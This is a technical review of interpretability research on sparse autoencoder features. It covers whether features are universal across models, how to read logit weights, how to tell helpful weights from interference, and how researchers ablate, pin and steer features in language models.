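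Unmatched features aren't necessarily noise. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that features that rarely reappear across seeds still concentrate in subspaces that do reappear. The SAEs seem to represent the same region with different axes. For example, if two SAEs each represent a plane with a pair of perpendicular axes, and one pair is rotated 45 degrees from the other, each axis has a cosine of only 0.71 with its best match, even though both pairs span the same plane.

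Comparing transformers A and B is also a weak test of universality, since they have the same architecture and training data. Bricken and colleagues point out that they had previously found neurons for base64, hexadecimal and all-capitals text in one-layer models with a different activation function. This evidence is broader, but it comes from a few recognisable examples rather than a systematic search.

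### Three base64 features in one model

Logit scatter plots can also show why one dictionary has several features for what looks like the same context. For example, the three base64 features in A/1 split up the tokens on which the single base64 feature in the smaller dictionary A/0 fires.

A/1/2357 fires mainly on letters, and A/1/2364 fires mainly on digits. Their logit weights are high for nearly the same tokens, except that A/1/2364 has much lower weights for digits. In a plot of one feature's weights against the other's, most base64 tokens are high on both axes, while digits are high only on the letter feature's axis.

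This happens because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token where it can. It would split the string "Bq89mp" into Bq, 89 and mp, not Bq, 8, 9 and mp. If the current token is the single digit 8, the next token therefore can't be the single digit 9. The model can use this rule to improve its predictions even in a random base64 string.

The third feature, A/1/1544, was harder to explain. The first clue was that it responded to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The researchers then decoded parts of the text that most strongly activated each of the three features. Only the examples for A/1/1544 contained stretches that decoded to readable ASCII text. The researchers had not planned to look for this distinction, which is hard to see in the encoded text.

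A similar comparison helped explain features that fire on every instance of one token, such as " P" at the start of a word. These looked like a waste of the MLP layer, because a model can predict what usually follows a token without using that layer. In larger dictionaries, the " P" feature split into many features for different contexts, each with different effects on the logits, so the single feature was a rough summary of them.

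To find such families, the team used a measure that didn't penalise a narrow feature for covering only part of a broad one. They computed the cosine similarity of two features' activations on only the tokens where the first feature fires, then on only those where the second fires, and kept the higher value. In the example of a feature split into equal halves, this measure gives 1 instead of 0.71. They linked two features when this value exceeded about 0.4.

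### How a correlation of 0.91 can accompany one of 0.23

The base64 features for letters and digits fire on different tokens but have similar logit weights. Matching features from different models often have similar activations but different logit weights. The two Arabic features, for example, have an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit weight correlation of only 0.23. Bricken and colleagues found similar gaps between the two correlations throughout the dictionary.

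They explain the low figure by the central cloud, which contains most of the vocabulary and is nearly uncorrelated between the two features. A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that a share $p$ of vocabulary tokens belongs to the context and that both features give these tokens an extra weight of $h$. Every weight also includes independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $Z$ is 1 for tokens in the context and 0 for all others, the two weights of a token are

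$$x = hZ + \varepsilon_x, \qquad y = hZ + \varepsilon_y$$

The noise terms are independent, so only the shared term $hZ$ contributes to the covariance, which is $p(1-p)h^2$. The variance of each weight is the same amount plus $\sigma^2$. The correlation is therefore

$$r = \frac{p(1-p)h^2}{p(1-p)h^2+\sigma^2}$$

If 1% of the vocabulary belongs to the context and the cluster is five standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, $r$ is about 0.20. The two features agree perfectly on which tokens to raise, and a reader would see the separate cluster at once, but the correlation is still low. With a cluster ten standard deviations out, it would rise to 0.50. (The figures are invented, though the first result is close to the 0.23 for Arabic.)

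The formula also helps explain the high activation correlation. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the text, so if the same formula applied, a correlation of 0.91 would require noise of only about 1% of $h$. Activations can have this little noise because the ReLU turns most weak responses into exact zeros.

A low logit weight correlation is therefore weak evidence that two features have different effects, and the cluster in the corner is more informative. This assumes that the cloud has little influence on the model's predictions, which the scatter plot alone can't show.

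### The PLOS ONE features and attribution similarity

The most extreme case in the 2023 study is a pair of features, A/1/3949 and B/1/3321, with an activation correlation of 0.98 and a negative logit weight correlation. Both fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and occasionally on the abbreviations for two other PLOS journals. Both predict the full stop that follows "pone".

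In the logit scatter plot, the full stop is the only token with a high weight from both features. Every other token is in the central cloud. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one token 20 standard deviations from the centre on both axes would add only about 0.008 to the correlation. If the weights in the cloud are slightly negatively correlated, the overall correlation can be negative even though the two features make the same useful prediction.

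Bricken and colleagues suggest that these features' effects on the other tokens may not matter, because the rest of the model already makes those tokens very unlikely in this position. A better comparison would measure how each feature changes the probabilities of tokens in real text. The direct method is to switch off each feature on each example and record the change in the loss, but this would have required too much computation.

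They used a cheaper approximation, which multiplies a feature's activation by its logit weight for the token that actually comes next. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i(t_j)$ on the token at position $j$, and $w_{i,t_{j+1}}$ is its logit weight for the following token, the attribution score is

$$a_{i,j} = f_i(t_j)\,w_{i,t_{j+1}}$$

Computing this score at many randomly sampled positions gives each feature an attribution vector. Attribution similarity is the correlation between two features' vectors.

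For the *PLOS ONE* pair, suppose the full stop always comes next and has a weight of 8 from one feature and 6 from the other (invented figures). The attribution scores are then 8 times the first feature's activations and 6 times the second's. Their correlation is 0.98, the same as that of the activations, and the thousands of other weights in the cloud don't affect it.

Across the dictionary, attribution similarity was closely related to activation similarity. Two features could fire on exactly the same tokens and still have an attribution similarity close to zero, if their weights for the next tokens were unrelated and averaged zero. The result therefore supports the idea that features firing together in the two models also help predict the same tokens. Bricken and colleagues concluded that activation correlation was a good stand-in for both kinds of similarity in their one-layer models.

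The measure doesn't count reductions in the logits of wrong tokens, so it would leave out most of a suppression feature's contribution. It also doesn't account for how probable the next token already was.

### Comparing features by their effects in later work

Researchers working on deeper models kept the first half of this method more often than the second. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features from different language models by activation correlation. They then tested whether the paired features had similar geometric relations within each model, for example whether two features close together in one model were paired with features close together in the other. They found high similarity, especially between middle layers.

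This result doesn't show that the paired features affect predictions in the same way. Lan and colleagues also removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their top five tokens. The first filter raised the scores considerably, so the result describes a selected group of features. The models in each comparison had to share a tokenizer, because the method compares activations token by token.

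*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) switched off neurons whose activations were highly correlated across five GPT-2 models. The models' predictions got worse, so these neurons matter, but matched neurons in different models could still have different effects.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the features' effects directly, but in image models. For each setting, he trained five SAEs from different seeds on one layer of an image encoder and matched their features by decoder direction. He then removed a feature, separately removed its match, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Across three settings, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed. None passed when he shuffled the matches or used an SAE whose decoder directions had stayed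 random.

A simpler version of the test compares what the two features add at the layer where the SAEs operate. The squared difference, relative to the squared size of the first feature's contribution, is

$$1+s^2-2sc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations and $s$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. The threshold for passing is an error of 0.25. The test is strict, since a pair with equal strengths and both cosines at 0.9 has an error of 0.38 and fails. Features with similar decoder directions still fail if they fire in different places. When Li kept every decoder direction but swapped the encoder weights among features, each pair had a decoder cosine of 1 and none passed.

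This calculation wrongly predicted the result of the full test for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images. Li added the calculation after seeing the main results, but it was also accurate on a second sample of features. In two of the three settings, only one layer came after the edit, so the effects had little opportunity to diverge. Language models may behave differently, especially when many layers follow the edit.

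*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about direction in small language models, where encoders can differ even when decoders agree. It lists the 2023 study among those that relied on decoder similarity, but that study's figures for models A and B are activation correlations, so the criticism doesn't apply to them.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison across language models in *SharedSAE*. They trained one dictionary for four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature, such as feature 500, is meant to represent the same thing in all four. The median activation correlation between models was about 0.79, and 0.72 on Wikipedia text that was not used to train the dictionary. Some of this agreement arises because the training deliberately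 aligns the features.

To compare effects, Ognev and colleagues added each of 280 selected features to each model at four times its typical strong activation, and listed the 30 tokens whose logits rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Lists based on the logit lens overlapped by 0.27, and lists for mismatched features by 0.00. The matched features therefore have related effects, but they are much less similar in which tokens they raise than in when they fire.

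The central cloud of the logit scatter plot can't lower this score the way it lowers a correlation, because the lists leave out most of the vocabulary. But unimportant tokens can still lower the score, because the lists have a fixed length. If a feature has only one important token, as the *PLOS ONE* features do, the other 29 places go to whichever tokens come next in the ranking. The comparison also counts translations as different tokens. One geology feature raised "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma but their Chinese equivalents in Qwen, so 0.19 probably understates the agreement in meaning.

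A second measure, which doesn't compare lists of tokens, uses the input and output scores that Arad and colleagues introduced. Ognev and colleagues checked whether features with high scores in one model also had high scores in another. The average correlation was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores, which they describe as partial functional alignment. In a one-layer model, activation correlation was a good guide to whether two features made the same predictions, but these results give much less reason to rely on it in deeper models.

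## Which logit weights affect predictions and which are interference

Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that the central cloud of a logit scatter plot is mainly interference. Later experiments confirmed that interference weights exist, but these weights also occur at the edges of the plot, so a reader can't trust a token just because it lies outside the cloud.

### Why a model can't set every weight separately

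In the 2023 model, all of a feature's logit weights depend on the same 128 numbers that the feature writes into the residual stream, so training can't adjust one token's weight without changing others. A feature trained to raise the logits of Arabic tokens will also raise or lower the logit of any other token whose unembedding vector overlaps with theirs.

This would happen even if dictionary learning had found the model's features perfectly. Suppose five features point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, and the model reads each one along its own direction. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 on its own output and 0 on the other four. The actual weights are the cosines of the angles between the directions, which are 1 for the feature's own output, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two on the far side. The largest unwanted weights are four fifths the size of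 the wanted one, so a reader couldn't safely identify the real connection by size alone.

### Toy models with a known answer

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) built small networks in which they knew what each weight should be, and described them in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. One network compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recovered them, so the only useful connections ran from each feature to itself. They removed each weight in turn, measured the change in the loss and coloured a histogram of the weights by the result. The histogram looked much like the 2023 plot for the Hebrew feature. When they trained a second network from a different seed and plotted its weights against those of the first, the real weights were high on both axes, while the interference weights were unrelated between the two networks.

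The base64 feature's weights have no such clear gap. To imitate them, the researchers trained networks to approximate a more complicated set of connections, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. In these networks, real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cut-off could separate them.

These networks show that interference can produce the patterns in the 2023 plots, but not that it did. The researchers chose the settings, including stopping training early, to make the results look more like those plots. They call the work preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in all of it.

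The note also distinguishes two definitions of interference. One compares each weight with the ideal weight, which the model would have with enough dimensions. The other depends on whether removing the weight increases the loss. Only the second is practical for language models, because nobody knows their ideal weights.

### A language model small enough to test

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Josh Batson applied the second definition to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code.

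They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a network that resembles an SAE but uses a few active features to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had used transcoders to trace connections through MLP layers, because a transcoder separates the fixed part of a connection from the part that depends on the text.

The fixed part is a virtual weight, which is the product of the matrices along a direct path between two components. It gives the effect of one unit of the first component on the second. The logit weights in the earlier plots are virtual weights from features to tokens. Turner and colleagues also calculated the weights from input tokens and positions to the logits and features, both directly and through attention, and the weights that determine where attention goes. All of these are exact products because the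 model has no layer norm.

Writing out every weight turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. The transcoder has 4,096 features, so about 17 million of the virtual weights (5%) are logit weights from features. The researchers added the transcoder's errors back into the logits as a separate correction, which they did not score.

### Effectiveness: does a weight change the prediction?

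Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the weight changes the model's output distribution, whether for better or worse. It is half the expected variance of the weight's contributions to the logits, where the variance is taken under the model's own output probabilities. A logit weight $w$ contributes to only one token's logit, so the formula becomes

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big] = \tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big]$$

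Here $a$ is the list of contributions to the logits, $s$ is the feature's activation, and $p$ is the probability the model gives the token. In this study, the average covers about 537 million positions in the text.

Suppose a weight adds 2 to a token's logit. If the token's probability is 0.001, the effectiveness at that position is ½ × 0.001 × 0.999 × 4, or about 0.002 nats. If the probability is 0.3, the effectiveness is ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 × 4, or 0.42 nats. The same increase has about 210 times the effect on a token that was already fairly likely.

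The formula approximates the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight, and it is accurate only for small changes. In these two cases the exact values are 0.0011 and 0.30. The formula overestimates both, but the contrast between them remains.

The formula's estimate can be far too low for a weight that suppresses a token. Suppose a token would have a probability of 0.3 without the weight, and the weight lowers its logit by 6. The probability falls to about 0.001. The formula uses this lowered probability, which makes $p(1-p)$ tiny, so it gives only 0.02 nats, while the exact divergence is 0.35 nats.

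### Helpfulness: is the change an improvement?

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. A positive value means that the model predicts better with the weight than without it. For a logit weight, the change in the loss at one position is

$$\Delta\ell = \ln\!\big(1-p\,(1-e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the token comes next}]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the token really comes next and 0 otherwise.

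Suppose a weight adds 2 to a token's logit, and the model gives that token a probability of 0.3 with the weight included. Removing the weight raises the loss by 1.70 nats if the token comes next and lowers it by 0.30 nats if another token does. The weight therefore helps on average in such positions if the token comes next more than 15% of the time. If the model's estimate of 30% is right, the average benefit is 0.30 nats, which is the KL divergence that effectiveness approximates.

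This connects the two scores. When the model's probabilities are accurate in the places where a weight acts, any change the weight makes is an improvement. A very effective weight can be harmful only if the probabilities there are badly wrong, and training would tend to correct such a large error. Training is much less likely to correct a harmful weight that barely changes the output.

Helpfulness is the more direct test, but it needs much more data because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness for every weight, but calculated helpfulness only for the weights in their examples and for random samples.

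### Four cases

The token "IN" has its largest direct weight on "utions", even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing this weight can therefore only improve predictions. The weight does little damage because other parts of the model keep "utions" very unlikely, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The most effective weight from "IN" is on "T", and the second most effective is on "E", which is the correct continuation in ACETYLCHOLINE.

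This weight connects an input token directly to an output token, with no learned feature in between. A poor transcoder therefore can't explain it, which makes it unusually clear evidence of interference.

The two rankings differ so much partly because effectiveness varies far more than size. Among the weights from "IN", the median weight is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is about 1/10,000 of the highest.

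For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the size of a logit weight is a good guide to whether it affects predictions. The largest positive weights belong to the Chinese full stop and to bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights help the model's predictions. The strongest negative weights belong to tokens such as " European", which also makes sense. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size gives nearly the same list. This feature resembles the Arabic and Hebrew features from 2023, whose top tokens also fit the text on which they fire.

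Feature 3013 fires mainly on the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights are on Arabic-script tokens. These weights are ineffective and harmful. A reader who saw only the logit histogram might conclude that the feature predicts Arabic. A coherent group of top tokens can still be interference, because tokens with similar unembedding vectors get similar weights, whether or not the weights are useful.

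One of the toy models suggests how such a mismatch could arise. It had two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets were never active together. The weights between the sets varied more than those within each set, and some were very large and negative. A network can tolerate large errors between features that are never active together. French and Arabic also rarely occur together, and a language model can tolerate even a large positive error between them if its other components make the Arabic tokens improbable.

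Sorting feature 3013's weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some of the feature's most harmful weights are also among its more effective ones, mixed in with helpful weights.

Reading a feature's *inputs* from its weights can be even more confusing. Feature 1254 fires strongly on newlines, mostly in blocks of code that declare variables or functions, and weakly on some other whitespace. Its largest positive direct inputs come from positions in the text, but position inputs through attention almost exactly cancel them. The weight from the newline token is small, and other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights.

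The most effective weights were a better guide. Attention gives the feature plenty of evidence about code on both newlines and other whitespace. Because of its negative weights, the feature needs much more evidence to fire on other whitespace than on newlines, so it fires mainly on newlines. A list of its largest positive weights would not show this. Liu and Deng classified features in larger models partly by comparing the features' encoder vectors with token embeddings, and a feature like this one would be hard to classify that way.

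### How many weights the model needs

To see whether these cases were typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from across the range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in every family of weights the most effective helpful one scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one. The gap was much less consistent when weights were ranked by raw size. The effectiveness scores range continuously over about ten orders of magnitude, so there was no natural boundary between effective and ineffective weights.

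They then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Weights removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 0.07 nats |

The full model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of a model that gives every token the same probability. Removing 70% of the virtual weights loses only about 0.2% of that improvement. But when the researchers kept only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, the model performed much worse.

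Removing the least effective weights first did far less damage than removing the smallest first, except among the features' negative logit weights, where it had no such advantage. One likely reason is that a weight that successfully suppresses a token gets a low effectiveness score, as described above. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of interference for weights on the left side of a logit histogram.

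In a random sample of 7,765 logit weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness, about 40% had negative mean helpfulness, and 12.7% had no effect. Many of the means are so close to zero that their sign could be chance, so these figures don't establish that nearly half of the weights are helpful. But even counting only weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, the helpful share was still in the tens of percent. That amounts to tens of millions of helpful logit weights in a model with 2.9 million parameters.

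In the sample, the total benefit from the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from the harmful ones. Most of that benefit comes from a much smaller group of weights. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights supply 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% supply 99%. But 2.43% of 331 million is still about 8 million weights, and the loss might change in unexpected ways if all the others were removed at once.

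They had hoped that removing interference would leave a sparse model whose connections a person could read. It didn't, and they doubt that a better score would help much. They suspect that individual tokens and features are the wrong units, and that the same model might look much sparser if researchers grouped tokens, for example by language or part of speech. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats separating real connections from interference as an open question for methods that split up a model's weights directly.

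Results are better in the toy setting. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trained a method to rank the weights of the network with 128 features and kept only the top-ranked ones. The reduced network had a lower loss than the original, so the discarded weights together had been raising the loss.

### Reading the extreme tokens of a logit plot

Researchers often summarise a feature by the ten or so tokens whose logits it raises most. This summary is right for the Chinese feature but wrong for feature 3013, and the shape of a logit histogram doesn't reliably distinguish the two cases. The top tokens are best treated as a hypothesis about what a feature predicts, and the obvious way to check it is to look at the text on which the feature fires. Arabic top tokens are consistent with the text on which the 2023 Arabic feature fires, but they should make a reader suspicious if the feature fires on French.

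The central cloud may consist mostly of interference, as conjectured, but some of its near-zero weights probably matter, because helpful weights occur at every size in the 2026 model. A small weight on a common, plausible token can affect predictions more than a large weight on a token that is never likely to come next. A token's position in the cloud therefore isn't enough to dismiss its weight.

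A logit plot could include the missing information by drawing each point at a size that reflects its effectiveness. The average $\mathbb{E}[s^2\,p(1-p)]$ doesn't involve the weight itself, so a researcher could compute it for every pair of feature and token in one pass through a body of text. On such a plot, the point for "utions" would be far to the right but almost too small to see.

A score for a single weight also depends on where the zero point is, because that determines how much removing the weight takes away. Removing the whole feature avoids this problem.

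It is unclear how far the results extend to other models. The model is tiny, its loss was still falling when training stopped, and it has no layer norm. Some of the transcoder's features respond to several unrelated things, and the four attention heads probably do too. A larger model has more dimensions but also more features to fit into them, so the share of interference could be higher or lower.

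### Coactivation measures in larger models

Neither effectiveness nor helpfulness is practical for every weight in a very large model. Researchers there have used a cheaper test, which asks whether the two ends of a connection are ever active together. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied it to transcoders with millions of features. If $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations, their two measures are

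$$\text{ERA}_{ij} = V_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\big[a_i\,\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\big], \qquad \text{TWERA}_{ij} = V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

Expected residual attribution (ERA) counts the source feature's activation only where the target feature is active. The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to places where the target is strongly active, since weak activations often have mixed meanings. Both are zero if the two features are never active together.

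In an 18-layer model, one feature promotes the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the connections by TWERA, many more of them made sense. A feature for the sport ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated ones disappeared. In a wider sample, a significant share of even the most extreme positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. The researchers say this only suggests interference, since rarer text might still use those connections.

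TWERA can also rank a connection with a small weight above one with a much larger weight. Suppose one source has an average activation of 5 where the target fires and a virtual weight of 0.1, while another has an average activation of 0.05 and a weight of 2. Their TWERA scores are 0.5 and 0.1, so the first ranks higher. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that the measure depends on the choice of text and can differ greatly from the underlying weights. TWERA also misses inhibition. If one feature always switches another off, the two never fire together, and their connection scores zero however important it is.

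Despite these faults, TWERA can reveal differences that top tokens don't show. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both fire on text about the colour green and raise the logits of similar "green" tokens. When a model had to name the colour of grass, turning down the first feature changed its answer to "Red", but turning down the second had no effect. TWERA connected the second feature mainly to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages, and turning it down did change the answer when the question asked for green's numerical code.

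The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank each group's features by how likely they were to have this effect. A score of 0 means Opus always put the right feature first, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank |
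|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same text and its top output tokens | 0.446 |
| The same text and its top later features by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The top tokens added almost nothing, and the connections to later features added somewhat more. Ten groups are a small sample, and the researchers had picked features with similar top tokens, so those tokens were of little use for telling the features apart. Even with all three kinds of information, Opus often ranked the wrong feature at or near the top.

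## Ablation, steering and random-weight controls

Researchers can make both plots without changing anything inside the model. The activation spectrum plot records how a feature behaves on ordinary text, and the logit scatter plot comes from multiplying weights. To find out what a feature causes, researchers have to change its activation and see how the predictions change. Bricken and colleagues did this by switching features off and by holding them at a high value. They also trained an SAE on a model with scrambled weights to see how much of what they had found could come from the text alone.

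### Three ways to overstate an effect

The first experiments addressed the three worries about logit weights mentioned earlier. Some invented figures illustrate how serious each could be. A weight of 0.01 at an activation of 8 raises a token's odds by only 8%, even if that token is at the top of the feature's list. A logit boost of 5 multiplies the odds by about 150, but if the token's probability would otherwise be one in a billion, it rises only to about one in 7 million. If layer norm's true scaling at some position is a quarter of the assumed scaling, a boost of 4 becomes a boost of 1, which multiplies the odds by 2.7 instead of 55.

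Running the real model with and without the feature deals with all three, because the result depends on the real activations, the other components and the real layer norm.

### Switching a feature off

To ablate feature $i$, Bricken and colleagues run the model on a whole passage up to the MLP layer and use the SAE to compute the feature's activation $f_i$ on every token. They then subtract the feature's contribution from the neuron activations at each position,

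$$\mathbf{x} \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{x} - f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

and run the rest of the model as usual. Everything else in $\mathbf{x}$ stays as it was, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. For each token in the passage, they record how much its log-likelihood changed.

The only attention layer comes before the MLP, so removing a feature at one position affects only the prediction made there. If the text is A B C and the feature is active only on B, removing it changes only the prediction of C.

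In the miniature model from the section on logit weights, the byte `\xd8` had a probability of 63% with the feature at an activation of 2, and 1% without it. If that byte comes next, ablation therefore lowers its log-likelihood by about 4.1 nats. A full stop had a probability of 3% with the feature and 20% without it, so if a full stop comes next, ablation raises its log-likelihood by about 1.9 nats.

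The real Arabic feature, A/1/3450, showed the same pattern. In one short passage where it was active on every token, ablating it made all the Arabic-script tokens less likely and the full stop more likely. The effects were similar but smaller in examples where the activation was about half as strong. The only tokens that the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts. This is reasonable for a feature that promotes Arabic characters, since any probability they gain has to come from other tokens.

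The team published ablations for every feature in an online browser, but the detailed argument that logit weights are reliable uses only a few features with clear contexts. Feature 3013 in the later one-layer model is a counterexample because its Arabic weights are ineffective.

Ablation can also understate what a feature does when several features do the same job. Suppose three features each add 4 to the logit of the correct token, which has a probability of 99.9%. Removing one of them lowers the probability to about 95% and raises the loss by 0.05 nats. Removing all three lowers the probability to 0.6% and raises the loss by 5.1 nats, more than 30 times the sum of the increases from removing each one alone. A small ablation effect may therefore mean that other features do the same job. This problem doesn't arise at the end of a long DNA sequence, where the DNA feature is the only one active.

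An ablation on ordinary text also can't reveal anything about tokens where the feature is already off, so it doesn't measure sensitivity.

### Holding a feature at its maximum

The second experiment, pinned sampling, adds a feature where it doesn't belong. Bricken and colleagues gave the model the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which has an obvious continuation that even a one-layer model should find. They then set A/1/3450 to its highest observed activation and let the model generate text. They report that, for this feature and others, the generated text matched their interpretation.

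Pinning shows that the feature can produce the effect when nothing else in the context would. When the model predicts Arabic within an Arabic passage, the attention layer and other features may contribute. But if it predicts Arabic after a list of numbers while the feature is pinned, the feature is the only plausible cause, at least for the first token.

After the first generated token, the evidence is harder to interpret, because each generated token becomes part of the input. The 2023 paper compares some features to the states of a simple state machine. A base64 feature, for example, raises the probability of tokens such as "Qg" and "zA", which activate the feature again at the next step. Pinning a feature may only have to start such a loop for the matching text to continue. In that case, a long run of matching text is weaker evidence than it looks.

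Pinning also gives little information about how much the feature matters at ordinary strength. As an invented example, suppose that after the list of numbers a comma has a probability of 95% and an Arabic byte has a probability of one in a million, and that the feature's weight on the byte is 2 higher than its weight on the comma. An activation of 3 raises the byte's logit by 6 relative to the comma's, but the comma is still more than 2,000 times as likely as the byte. An activation of 10 raises it by 20, which makes the byte about 500 times as likely as the comma.

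Pinning a feature may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. A/1/3450 normally stays off on the first half of a split Arabic character, where a different feature fires. If researchers hold it at its maximum throughout, it keeps promoting the start of a new character when the model should be finishing the current one. A very large activation can also weaken all the other components through layer norm. In a deeper model, every later layer also processes the unusual state.

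### Detecting a concept and promoting it

The Arabic feature both detects Arabic text and promotes Arabic tokens. Researchers often assume that features in general work this way when they steer larger models. Steering means changing a model's activations as it runs to push its output towards a concept, and researchers commonly choose a feature for this because it activates on text about that concept.

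Arad and colleagues tested whether that is a good way to choose. They computed the input and output scores described earlier for 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the tested feature's activation by ten times that of the prompt's most active feature. The score depends on the rank and probability of the highest-ranking of the feature's 20 favoured tokens.

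The "primary" feature had a high input score and almost no output score. Steering with it had no clear effect at moderate strength, but at high strength the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The feature does influence the output, but it seems to represent the word that has just occurred, which later layers use to predict what usually follows. By contrast, a feature at layer 22 with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 promoted the word "hair". When steered with it at a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at a higher strength it repeated "hair" over and over.

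Even the features that score high on both measures often promote a word that goes with the concept rather than the concept itself. One feature whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses", and one for "mission" made it write "statement".

A broader test of steering generated up to 20 tokens from each of 50 prompts and counted how many of the feature's 20 favoured tokens appeared. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Later layers averaged higher, at about 0.8, but filtering by output score still helped within them.

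This test is partly circular, because the output score and the success measure use the same list of favoured tokens. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent check. It combines ratings of whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction.

| Method, on instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
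| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered score with AxBench's original score. The filter improved the score from their own rerun by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the gain appeared before any filtering, and they suggest that different test instructions or an unstable language-model rater may explain it. The filtered score also averages only the features that pass, so the filter doesn't help someone steer towards a concept whose only feature fails it.

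Activation evidence is also a weak guide to which features to steer with when the scores are based on something other than matching tokens. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examined methods that pick the features whose activations correlate most strongly with a target behaviour. Across several steering methods and tasks, the top-scoring features were not the best ones to steer with.

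### Describing features by their outputs

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, put the question in terms of descriptions. They had GPT-4o mini describe each feature from one of three kinds of evidence:

- the text that activates it most;
- the 50 tokens at each end of its logit weights, computed with the logit lens;
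- the tokens whose logits changed most when they held the feature at a high value on 32 random prompts.

The researchers then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a second language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. A description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. For the output test, they amplified the feature while the model wrote, and did the same with each of two random features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. They chose amplification strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions by fixed amounts, measured by KL divergence, to avoid amplification that was too weak or too destructive.

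Descriptions of SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B passed the output test 49.2% of the time when based on activating text, 56.5% when based on logit weights, and 54.9% when based on measured logit changes. On the input test the order was reversed. Combining activating text with logit weights raised the pass rate on the input test to 66.9%, about 10 points above activating text alone, so logit evidence can also improve a description of when a feature fires.

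The measured changes did no better than the weights here, although they come from an intervention. But the output test is noisy and coarse. Its two alternatives are random features, so a vague description may be enough to pick the right texts, and a pass rate of 56.5% still leaves many failures.

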